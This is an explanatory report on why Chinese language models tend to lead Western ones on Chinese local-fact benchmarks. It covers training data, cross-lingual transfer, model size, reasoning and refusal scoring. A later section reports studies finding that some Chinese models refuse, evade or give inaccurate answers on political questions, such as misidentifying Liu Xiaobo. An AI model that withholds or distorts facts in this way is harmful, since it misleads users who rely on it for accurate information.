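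Other tasks that require little factual knowledge show no consistent home-language advantage either. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026), a test of language comprehension, GPT-4o was the most accurate of three models in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 came first in Italian and Turkish. The best evidence for an advantage comes from *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one graph task and equally well in both languages on the others.

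*MedFact* (2025), which is closer to a factuality test, had models look for errors in Chinese medical texts and in English translations of them. Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better in English, but Gemini improved more, from 62.2 to 67.5 on a score that rewards finding errors and avoiding false alarms. Doubao therefore compared better with Gemini in Chinese than in English, but by less than 5.3 points, and one pair of models is weak evidence about Chinese and Western models in general.

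The same log-odds calculation on the translated exam questions that Zhang, Fei and colleagues used gives a home-language advantage of 0.79 on questions about Chinese culture but only 0.09 on general questions. The 0.42 from DeepSeek's 2026 scores lies between the two, but the Chinese models in Zhang and Fei's study were much smaller than DeepSeek's, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Language can matter more for local facts because models often fail to use in one language what they learned in another. In *KoLasSimpleQA*, Jiang and colleagues also asked their questions in English translation. This improved most models' answers on global facts, but the models generally did better on local facts in the original language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) measured this failure directly in *ECLeKTic* by asking about 384 facts in 12 languages. Each fact came from a Wikipedia article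 that existed in only one of those languages, and 35 came from the Chinese edition. When GPT-4o answered correctly in a fact's original language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 67% of the time. The figure was 65% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5%, compared with 40.3% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 38.9% for Mistral Nemo, which are similar in size. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher, but the gains slowed beyond 14 billion parameters. If the largest Chinese models still have some of this weakness, part of their home-language advantage comes from failing to recall in English facts that they can recall in Chinese. The formula can't separate this failure from having learned more facts, because a drop in the English score raises H as much as an equal rise in the Chinese score.

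## How training data could produce the advantage

Chinese models probably do better on Chinese local facts mainly because those facts appear more often in their training text. In experiments with small models, facts learned in one language carry over poorly to a language with a different script, so English text cannot easily make up for missing Chinese text. This explanation is harder to confirm for the rankings of commercial models, because their developers publish little about how much Chinese text they use.

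### From a sentence in the training text to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. During pretraining, the model predicts one token after another, and the training program slightly adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Training on a sentence that names the opera singer Wu Qianfeng's teacher therefore makes the model slightly more likely to produce that name after similar words.

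A model rarely learns a fact from a single sentence in its training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added invented facts to models' training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and worded each one in many different ways. The models did no better than chance on facts that never appeared. Accuracy rose with the number of appearances, quickly at first and then more slowly.

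Developers influence how often a fact appears in training when they decide which documents to repeat. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes research models that trained on 93.4% of their documents only once, but on Wikipedia and books several times. The models were therefore more likely to learn a fact from an encyclopaedia than one from an ordinary web page.

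The language of the text matters because a Chinese sentence about Wu Qianfeng mostly strengthens links between Chinese tokens. An English question about him contains different tokens, so to answer it, the model must also have learned that the Chinese and English spellings of his name refer to the same person. Many texts give both spellings for a famous person, but few do so for a minor opera singer.

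### How much carries over between languages

Gaber and colleagues trained models from scratch on half English and half Arabic or Russian text. They added 2,048 invented facts, each of which appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For questions in language A, they estimated how much accuracy rose with each appearance in language A and in the other language, B:

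$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

N is the number of times a fact appears in each language, and β is the gain from one appearance. The ratio of β_B to β_A is the value of an appearance in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. It would be 100% if the language made no difference.

For English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues found a ratio of 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, the ratio was 1.9% in the smaller model. Even at 5.9%, a hundred appearances in the other language help only about as much as six in the language of the question.

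To find the cause, they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. Nothing carried over between the copies, so separate tokens are enough to block the transfer, even when grammar and vocabulary are the same. When they replaced Arabic words with the tokens of their English translations, the smaller model's ratio rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary that matched Arabic words to unrelated English ones, it reached only 3.0%. The experiment did not include Chinese, but Chinese and English also have different scripts and share few tokens, so a similar barrier is likely.

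ECLeKTic, which tests models on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, also suggests that a shared script helps models transfer facts between languages. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts most easily between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages in the test. It also transferred facts more easily between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, than from Japanese to most other languages.

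However, the best models in ECLeKTic could recall more than 60% of the facts they knew in one language when asked in another. This figure isn't directly comparable to the tiny ratios above because it measures something different and comes from far larger models, whose training text nobody could check. Goldman and colleagues assume that a fact is rare in a language if that language's Wikipedia has no article on the subject, but the fact may still appear elsewhere on the web. The models may therefore have learned some of these facts directly in the second language rather than transferring them from the first. Gaber and colleagues ruled this out by inventing the facts, but only for small models.

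Some failures occur even though the model has learned the fact. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly detailed hints and measured how many of the facts it knew in the original language it could also answer in the others:

| Information added to the question | Facts carried over (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| Name of the original language | 70.0 |
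| Title of the original article, in its own language | 75.8 |
| Text of the original article | 96.0 |

The title usually doesn't contain the answer, but it contains the tokens that accompanied the fact in training. The last row shows that Gemini had little trouble reading in one language and answering in another. Its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found much the same with newer models and five languages, including Chinese. They gave each model two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language that contained a recent fact missing from the English one. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the other large models found the fact about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. When the two articles contradicted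 each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

### Why local facts depend on local text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested how much a model can learn about a subject without reading about it in the language of the question. They continued training a small English model on Persian text from which they had removed selected sentences. They then tested it on 500 facts in Persian, each with four plausible wrong answers, so guessing would score 20%.

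| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| All sentences about the tested subjects removed | 32.4 |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 |
| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2 |
| Complete | 46.6 |

Without any Persian sentences about the tested subjects, the model improved less than a third as much as it did with the complete text. Removing unrelated text didn't lower its scores, so the lower scores come from the missing facts and not from having less Persian text overall. Even the smaller improvement may overstate what the model carried over from English, since learning Persian could also have made it better at guessing.

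Of the 500 facts, 114 concerned Persian history, people or culture. Their subjects were about as common in the Persian text as those of the other facts. In the English text, they had a median of 284 mentions, compared with about 196,000 for the subjects of the other facts. When the researchers asked about the Persian-related facts in English, the model that had seen no Persian sentences about them got 21.1% right, hardly better than guessing, compared with 60.6% on the other facts.

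Oji and colleagues found that the model got right in Persian only 25.0% of the local facts it had got right in English, compared with 41.5% of the general facts. They conclude that local facts hardly carry over, but the 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, and the model probably guessed many of those in English. A safer conclusion is that the English text never taught the model most of the local facts, so there was little to carry over.

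Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of what this means for a model trained mostly on English. If t is the value of an English mention relative to a Chinese one, then the number of mentions that count towards an answer in Chinese is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{zh}} + t \times N_{\text{en}}$$

With t at 5.9%, 196,000 English mentions would be equivalent to about 11,600 Chinese ones, but 284 would be equivalent to only 17. These figures come from other languages and small models, and the formula is unreliable for such large numbers, but the contrast is too large to depend on the details. A model can learn the capital of Lombardy from English text and name it in Chinese, but it needs Chinese text to learn who taught Wu Qianfeng.

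Extra Chinese text in DeepSeek-R1's training data would explain why its large lead over GPT-4o is limited to Chinese local facts, since that text would help little with Korean or Thai ones.

### Translating the questions into English

Jiang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o that was not being tested translate the KoLasSimpleQA questions into English. Most models then improved only on global facts and generally did worse on local ones. If Western models simply had trouble understanding Chinese questions, translation should have helped with both.

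Translation also narrowed the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy, from 13 points to 6 on global facts but only from 50 to 48 on local facts.

The drop on local facts supports the idea that models store many of them in a form that is easier to retrieve in the original language. But some of the loss may come from the translations themselves. Many Chinese characters share a spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a translated name can fit several people. The English answer to the question about Wu Qianfeng's teacher is "Chan Fei Nong", which combines a Cantonese spelling of the surname with a Mandarin spelling of the given name. A model might store facts about the singer but fail to connect them to this spelling.

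### What developers disclose about their Chinese text

DeepSeek partly credits DeepSeek-V3's strong Chinese result to extra training text on Chinese knowledge, but testing that explanation directly would require knowing how much Chinese text each model was trained on. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports an increase from 7 trillion training tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, but does not break the total down by language. *DeepSeek-V4* describes more than 32 trillion tokens, including a larger multilingual collection meant to capture little-known facts from different cultures, but does not give the Chinese share either.

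The training data for the research models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* was 80% English and 20% Chinese by token count. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and their data mixture is weak evidence of what companies use in their main products.

What a model learns depends on the amount of text, so the percentage of its training data that is Chinese is not enough on its own. If Chinese made up 20% of a 7-trillion-token collection, the model would be trained on 1.4 trillion Chinese tokens. With a 32-trillion-token collection, a Chinese share of just 5% would provide 1.6 trillion. A large Western model could therefore be trained on more Chinese text than a smaller Chinese model, even if Chinese is a minor part of its training data.

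Chinese developers might also have access to text that foreign companies find hard to collect, such as posts on closed social platforms or articles from Baidu Baike. The KoLasSimpleQA results can be explained without such access, because all the Chinese questions in that test come from the Chinese Wikipedia, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 still easily beat GPT-4o on the local ones. DeepSeek may have repeated those articles more often in training, or collected more Chinese web pages that mention the same facts. Exclusive sources could matter more on Chinese SimpleQA, which also draws on Baidu Baike. Separate scores for the questions from each encyclopaedia would help show whether they do.

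### Other possible causes

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could also favour Chinese models if their developers concentrate on the questions Chinese users ask. The Qwen team lists factuality among its goals for this stage of Qwen2.5. But post-training seems to add few facts. In HalluQA, chat training usually lowered the score on knowledge questions. On the English benchmark SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 55.2% of questions correctly before post-training and 57.9% after it, at its highest reasoning setting. This suggests that pretraining supplied most of the knowledge, although the two tests used different instructions. DeepSeek does not publish the same comparison for Chinese SimpleQA, which would be more useful here.

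Data filtering could also produce the advantage. Alibaba used its older Qwen2 models to judge the quality of training text for Qwen2.5. A model strong in Chinese may be better at recognizing good Chinese text, which would pass an existing advantage on to the next generation. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* mentions improved filtering in several languages but no preference for Chinese sources.

Filtering can also remove local facts. The Qwen team cut back on text about online shopping, social media and entertainment and added more about science and technology. This could easily have removed pages about television dramas and opera singers. In He and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-72B had F-scores of 36.3 on Chinese Culture and 37.1 on Life, Art and Culture, compared with 53 to 58 on the other four topics. The lower scores are consistent with the loss of local facts through filtering, although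 the two topics may simply be harder.

Developers could also tune their models towards the tests, for instance by training them on similar questions. This cannot explain the earliest results. He and colleagues tested 41 models before they published Chinese SimpleQA, and the Chinese models already had a large lead on Chinese culture. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, before KoLasSimpleQA, and still beat GPT-4o on its questions about Chinese local facts. Newer scores on Chinese SimpleQA are more likely to reflect such tuning, because developers have had time to prepare for the public test and use it to advertise their models.

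### An experiment that could separate the causes

The clearest test would be to train several models on the same total number of tokens, varying only the share of Chinese text, such as 5%, 20% and 50%. Researchers would then ask each model newly written questions about local and global facts in both languages, before and after the same post-training.

If training text is the main cause, scores on Chinese local facts should rise with the share of Chinese training text even before post-training, while scores on global facts should change much less. English scores might fall because the models would see less English text, which would further increase the home-language advantage. If post-training is the main cause, changing the share of Chinese text should matter little, and a lead should appear only when developers add post-training aimed at Chinese users. If the lead comes from tuning models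 to the tests, it should shrink on new questions.

The Persian experiment comes close to this design, because Oji and colleagues changed which facts the text contained and removed unrelated text as a control. They found that missing text in the language of the question can cause a large drop in accuracy. But they tested only one small model design and did not vary the overall share of Persian.

DeepSeek's models offer a less controlled comparison. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 42.2% on MultiLoKo, the test of local facts in 31 languages, compared with 38.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. V4-Flash's larger collection of multilingual training text may have helped. However, DeepSeek also changed the model's design and the rest of its training text, and the score on the English SimpleQA Verified rose too, from 28.3% to 30.1%.

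## Whether the advantage shrinks as models grow

Larger models store more facts, so a large enough Western model might contain the Chinese facts that a smaller one lacks. Whether the evidence shows this depends on how models of different sizes are compared. In 2024, Chinese models led Western models of similar size by as much at about 70 billion parameters as at about 7 billion. Within DeepSeek's V4 family, the larger model loses the advantage over GPT-5.4 that the smaller one has, mainly because its English score catches up. Comparing the best models of successive years can show the advantage shrinking or not, depending on which Chinese model is counted as the best.

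### Similar-sized models in 2024

He et al. tested small and large models from several developers, so their results show whether the Chinese lead on Chinese SimpleQA narrows as models grow. The table gives the lead in F-score points. ByteDance and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so the last row pairs each company's cheaper model with its main one.

| Chinese models | Western models | Lead, small | Lead, large | Culture lead, small | Culture lead, large |
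|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 10.2 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 7.1 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Doubao, lite and pro | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 5.6 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 22.4 |

The overall lead hardly changed in any row, although every model family gained about 22 points between its small and large versions. The culture lead grew in two rows and shrank in one. There are only 323 culture questions, so a change in that lead has a margin of error of roughly nine points, and none of these changes is strong evidence that the lead depends on model size.

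Whether Qwen's relative lead over Llama shrinks with model size depends on whether the ratio compares correct answers or failures. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 27.9 is 58% higher than Llama-3.1-8B's 17.7, while Qwen2.5-72B's 50.2 is only 25% higher than Llama-3.1-70B's 40.2, so the lead shrinks by this measure. It grows when measured by failures, because the small Qwen model left 12% fewer questions without a correct answer than the small Llama model did, and the large Qwen model left 16% fewer than the large Llama model.

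Log-odds treat successes and failures symmetrically. As a rough guide, converting the F-scores to log-odds gives Qwen a lead over Llama of 0.59 for the small models and 0.41 for the large ones. DeepSeek's lead falls from 0.43 to 0.28, and Doubao's stays at about 0.24. This is the strongest evidence from the 2024 pairs that the advantage shrinks, though it is modest.

### How much larger a Western model has to be

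Another measure of the lead is how many more parameters a Western model needs for the same score. Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same as Qwen2.5-3B (17.7 and 17.3), and Llama-3.1-70B about the same as Qwen2.5-32B (40.2 and 41.1). Llama needed between two and three times as many parameters at both sizes. The largest Llama 3.1 model had more than five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, but in DeepSeek's test of December 2024 it answered 50.4% of the questions correctly, only two points more.

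The difference is much larger on Chinese culture. Llama-3.1-70B scored 22.9, between Qwen2.5-7B (20.1) and Qwen2.5-14B (30.2), so it has roughly eight times as many parameters as a Qwen model would need for the same score. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, with well over 100 billion parameters, scored 10.6, slightly less than the Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

Qwen was unusually good for its size, but some other Chinese families had little or no overall lead. Yi-1.5-9B scored 18.4, hardly more than Llama-3.1-8B, and the older Baichuan2-7B scored 14.0. On culture, however, Yi scored 17.2 and Baichuan2 scored 14.6, both well above Llama's 8.5. This is consistent with the culture lead coming from Chinese training text, which all of these developers presumably used, rather than from generally better models.

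KoLasSimpleQA also suggests that size is a slow way to acquire local facts. These are the shares of correct answers that Jiang and colleagues found, averaged over the test's languages:

| Smaller and larger model | General facts (%) | Local facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 52.5 → 83.5 | 14.3 → 23.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 74.4 → 89.9 | 23.4 → 34.2 |

The gain on local facts is also smaller in log-odds, less than half the gain on general facts in both families. Even the larger models missed about two thirds or more of the local facts. A Western developer that only makes its model bigger should therefore catch up on general knowledge well before it catches up on local facts, such as those about Cantonese opera singers.

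### Adding the English scores

Measuring the home-language advantage also requires English scores, which are hard to use for small models because the English SimpleQA is very hard. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which introduces a Korean version of the test, reports that Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both with 4 billion parameters, answered 4.2% and 3.1% of the English questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.7% correctly, partly because it declined to answer 89% of them.

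When two models both score close to zero, neither can lead by much. Even if Qwen2.5-7B had answered every English question wrongly, its advantage over Llama-3.1-8B would have been at most 11.4 points. For the larger pair, the advantage is about 14 points, because Qwen2.5-72B led Llama-3.1-70B by 10.1 points in Chinese and trailed it by 3.8 in English. The advantage in points may therefore appear to grow with size only because the English test begins to separate the larger models. The English scores also come from different testers, so a difference of two or three points is not evidence of real growth.

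A better comparison appeared in July 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores in both languages for four pretrained models, all under the same test conditions. The only Western one is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, which scored 23.7% in English and 53.5% in Chinese. The last two columns are new arithmetic on Moonshot's scores:

| Chinese model | Parameters (billions) | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Advantage over Maverick (points) | Advantage (log-odds) |
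|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 10.3 | 50.5 | 10.5 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 26.5 | 72.1 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,043 | 35.3 | 77.6 | 12.6 | 0.54 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the most useful of the three because it scores nearly the same as Maverick in English. In Chinese it scores almost 19 points higher. Both models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so at least one large Chinese model still had a clear advantage over a large Western one in 2025.

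It is less clear whether the advantage shrinks as the Chinese model grows. It falls steadily in log-odds but shows no trend in percentage points. The three Chinese models also come from different developers, were trained on different text, and are compared only with Maverick. Moonshot explains that closer matches among the largest open models were not possible because Alibaba had not released the pretrained version of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Meta had not released its larger Llama 4 Behemoth.

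### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The clearest evidence that the advantage shrinks comes from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. DeepSeek trained them in largely the same way, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens respectively, so most of the difference between them should come from size.

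*DeepSeek-V4* gives their scores on Chinese SimpleQA and the English SimpleQA Verified at three levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Chinese, Flash → Pro (%) | Gain in points (log-odds) | English, Flash → Pro (%) | Gain in points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 → 75.8 | 4.3 (0.22) | 23.1 → 45.0 | 21.9 (1.00) |
| High | 73.2 → 77.7 | 4.5 (0.24) | 28.9 → 46.2 | 17.3 (0.75) |
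| Max | 78.9 → 84.4 | 5.5 (0.37) | 34.1 → 57.9 | 23.8 (0.98) |

On the Max setting, the larger model gains more than four times as many points over Flash in English as in Chinese. This is partly because Flash already answers almost 80% of the Chinese questions correctly, which leaves less room for improvement. But the English gain is also 2.6 times as large in log-odds, and the ratio is higher on the other two settings.

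The log-odds calculation treats 100% as the highest possible score, but the real limit may be lower if some reference answers are wrong. If the limit for Chinese were 92%, the Chinese gain on Max would rise to 0.61, still well short of 0.98. The limit can hardly be much lower, since Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 90.1% for the pretrained version of ERNIE 5.0. A ceiling effect therefore probably explains some but not all of the difference between the languages.

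DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker results to its size, saying that models with more parameters retain more knowledge during pretraining. Pro was already 25 points ahead of Flash on SimpleQA Verified before post-training, which supports this explanation.

That doesn't explain why English benefits more. The English test may cover rarer facts, which a small model of any origin would miss. Or Chinese facts may appear often enough in DeepSeek's training text for even the smaller model to learn them, while many English facts appear so rarely that only the larger model does.

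If the test is the only reason, a Western family such as Llama should also gain more in English. Among the questions it attempted, Llama 3.1 went from 15.1% correct at 8 billion parameters to 37.1% at 70 billion in English, and from 18.6% to 42.3% in Chinese. The two gains are nearly equal, both in percentage points and in log-odds. This favours the explanation based on training text, but only weakly, because the Llama models are older and far smaller than DeepSeek's and declined most of the English questions.

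Whatever the cause, it greatly changes the home-language advantage. On the Max setting, Flash has an advantage of 13.3 points (0.59 in log-odds) over GPT-5.4, while Pro has none. Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 in Chinese is more than three times Flash's 2.1 points, but Pro also beats GPT-5.4 in English.

Only the Chinese model grows in this comparison. DeepSeek did not compare Flash with a smaller GPT model, which might have had an English score as weak as Flash's. The result therefore shows that a Chinese model can lose its advantage over a particular Western rival as it grows, but not that the advantage shrinks when both sides grow.

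The pattern also does not hold across Chinese developers. *Step 3.5 Flash* lists pretrained models from five companies. StepFun's own model, which has 196 billion parameters, scored 63.2% in Chinese and 31.6% in English, while Kimi K2, more than five times as large, scored 77.6% and 35.3%. Kimi K2 leads by 14.4 points in Chinese but only 3.7 in English, the reverse of what happened within DeepSeek's family. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is larger than StepFun's model but scored 11 points lower in English, so differences in training can evidently outweigh even large differences in size.

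### The best models of 2024 and 2026

A comparison across years would ideally start with o1-preview and Doubao-pro-32k, the best Western and Chinese models of November 2024, but He and colleagues compared the models' English results only by rank. The following table instead uses three developers' comparisons that include scores in both languages. From each, it takes the Chinese model and the Western model that scored highest on Chinese SimpleQA.

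| Comparison | Best Chinese and Western model | Chinese model's lead in Chinese | Chinese model's lead in English | Advantage in points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 5.5 | −13.3 | 18.8 (0.86) |
| Baidu, February 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.7 | −2.7 (−0.08) |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.5 | −17.7 | 16.2 (0.69) |

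DeepSeek's figures show that the advantage has shrunk slightly since 2024. Baidu's figures show that it had disappeared for ERNIE 5.0 by early 2026, because the model scored 74.0% on the English SimpleQA, more than any Western model in the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an advantage of more than 20 points in the same comparison, trailing GPT-5 by 23.3 points in English but by only 2.7 in Chinese.

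ERNIE's result deserves some caution because Baidu tested its own model. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* also states that post-training improved on the pretrained model's results on both tests, but its tables show the Chinese score falling from 90.1% to 86.0%. Baidu's test conditions may also produce higher scores. It measured the pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2 at 74.2% on Chinese SimpleQA, while StepFun's report lists the same model at 68.0%.

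Even reliable scores would not show that model size alone caused a change between years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2.4 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek also trained it on more than twice as much text and had it reason before answering. More text does not guarantee a better score either. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* points out that DeepSeek-V3 beat Qwen2.5-72B by 16.4 points on Chinese SimpleQA despite training on 14.8 trillion tokens to Qwen's 18 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 had nine times the parameters and extra Chinese text, and the scores cannot show how much each contributed.

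V4-Flash helps separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes, because it is newer than DeepSeek-V3 but less than half as large. Without reasoning, it scored 71.5% in Chinese, almost seven points more than DeepSeek-V3. In English it scored 23.1%, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3 on the older version of the test. Better data and methods apparently raised the Chinese score without an increase in size, while the English score changed little until DeepSeek built the much larger Pro model.

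## How refusals, reasoning and web search change the ranking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked anywhere from second to eleventh on Chinese SimpleQA in 2024, depending on how the score treated questions the model declined to answer. Reasoning before answering can also move a model several places. Web search has the largest effect, because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have learned it in training. The ranking then depends heavily on how well each product searches.

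### What a declined answer costs

He et al. found that GPT-4o declined 1.4% of the questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 27.4%. GPT-4o gave more correct answers (59.3% versus 46.2%) but also more wrong ones (39.3% versus 26.4%). Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

A fixed penalty makes that choice explicit. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and a declined question counts as zero, the score is

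$$S_k = C - k \times I$$

If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). That is 50% for a penalty of one point and 67% for a penalty of two. The table shows how the eight models with the highest F-scores rank among all 41 under each measure. The penalty columns were calculated for this report from the published results.

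| Model | F-score | Correct answers (no penalty) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Correct given attempted | Fewest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen-Max | 5 | 6= | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 | 6= | 8 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
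| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 8 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

o1-preview comes first on every measure because it gave both the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. Claude moves the most. It draws level with GPT-4o at a penalty of about one point and with GLM-4-Plus at 1.7, but it would not overtake Doubao until a wrong answer cost more than 11 points.

The penalty also reverses the order of the two groups. The four Chinese models in the table lead the four Western ones by an average of 1.3 points without a penalty, but trail by 1.0 with a penalty of one point. Both gaps are small, and the reversal comes from Claude alone, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between Chinese and Western models. The model that declined the most questions, out of all 41, was also Chinese. It was ByteDance's Doubao-lite-4k, which declined 31.2%.

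Declining questions helps a model only if it would have got them wrong. InternLM2.5-1.8B, a very small Chinese model, declined almost as many questions as Doubao-lite and still answered 63.6% of the test incorrectly. Claude was much better at choosing which questions to decline, but its caution probably does not fully explain why it gave fewer correct answers than GPT-4o. To match GPT-4o, it would have had to get 48% of the declined questions right, which is unlikely if those were the ones it was least sure of.

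### Refusals after safety training

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the fact or because its training discourages it from discussing the subject. Chinese SimpleQA gives both kinds of refusal the same grade. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, also had difficulty telling them apart, because some apparent refusals came from models that lacked information about the person.

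DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA (63.7% vs. 68.0%) but higher on the English SimpleQA (30.1% vs. 24.9%). DeepSeek attributed the lower Chinese score mainly to refusals that followed R1's safety training.

The scores at each stage of R1's training partly support this explanation:

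| Version | Training added | Chinese SimpleQA (%) | English SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Practice on reasoning tasks only | 66.4 | 30.3 |
| Dev1 | Restart with a small set of worked examples | 58.8 | 17.8 |
| Dev2 | More practice on reasoning tasks | 64.2 | 28.2 |
| Dev3 | Large set of examples, including writing and factual questions | 66.9 | 24.9 |
| R1 | Final practice on all kinds of request, with rewards for helpful and safe answers | 63.7 | 30.1 |

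In the final stage of R1's training, the Chinese score fell by 3.2 points, or about 96 questions, while the English score rose by 5.2. A general loss of knowledge would have lowered both. Refusals on particular Chinese questions would explain the pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the Chinese score had already changed by more than seven points between R1-Zero and Dev1 for reasons unrelated to safety, and DeepSeek does not report what share of questions R1 declined.

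Other tests suggest that R1 refuses more often than V3 only on certain subjects. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions in Chinese, compared with 59.8% for V3. But R1 declined fewer questions than V3 on the Chinese local facts in KoLasSimpleQA.

Post-training can change the measured home-language advantage even when the pretraining text stays the same. By DeepSeek's figures, V3's advantage over GPT-4o is 22.6 points, while R1's is 13.1. About half of the difference comes from R1's lower Chinese score and the rest from its higher English score.

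A company's chatbot may also refuse more often than the model behind it. DeepSeek's online service checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends any matches to DeepSeek-V3 for review, and it can then retract the answer. One review rule requires answers to comply with local laws and policies. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it independently avoids this filter, so the same model can have two refusal rates.

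Refusals are far more common on political questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%, while no Western model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, which includes omitting the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for Western models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Refusal rates also leave out evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that 23% of Chinese-language political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by pointing to official channels, compared with 2% in English. In *Detection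 Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. The factuality tests largely avoid such questions. Chinese SafetyQA excludes political material, and the instructions for writing Chinese SimpleQA questions use the year China joined the World Trade Organization as an example of a political question.

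### Reasoning before answering

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 75.8% on Chinese SimpleQA without reasoning and 84.4% with reasoning at the highest setting, "Max". It ranks second among the six models in *DeepSeek-V4*, but would have ranked fifth if it alone had not reasoned. Most of the gain comes between the "High" and "Max" settings. For "Max", DeepSeek increased the space for reasoning from 128,000 to 384,000 tokens and penalized long reasoning less during training.

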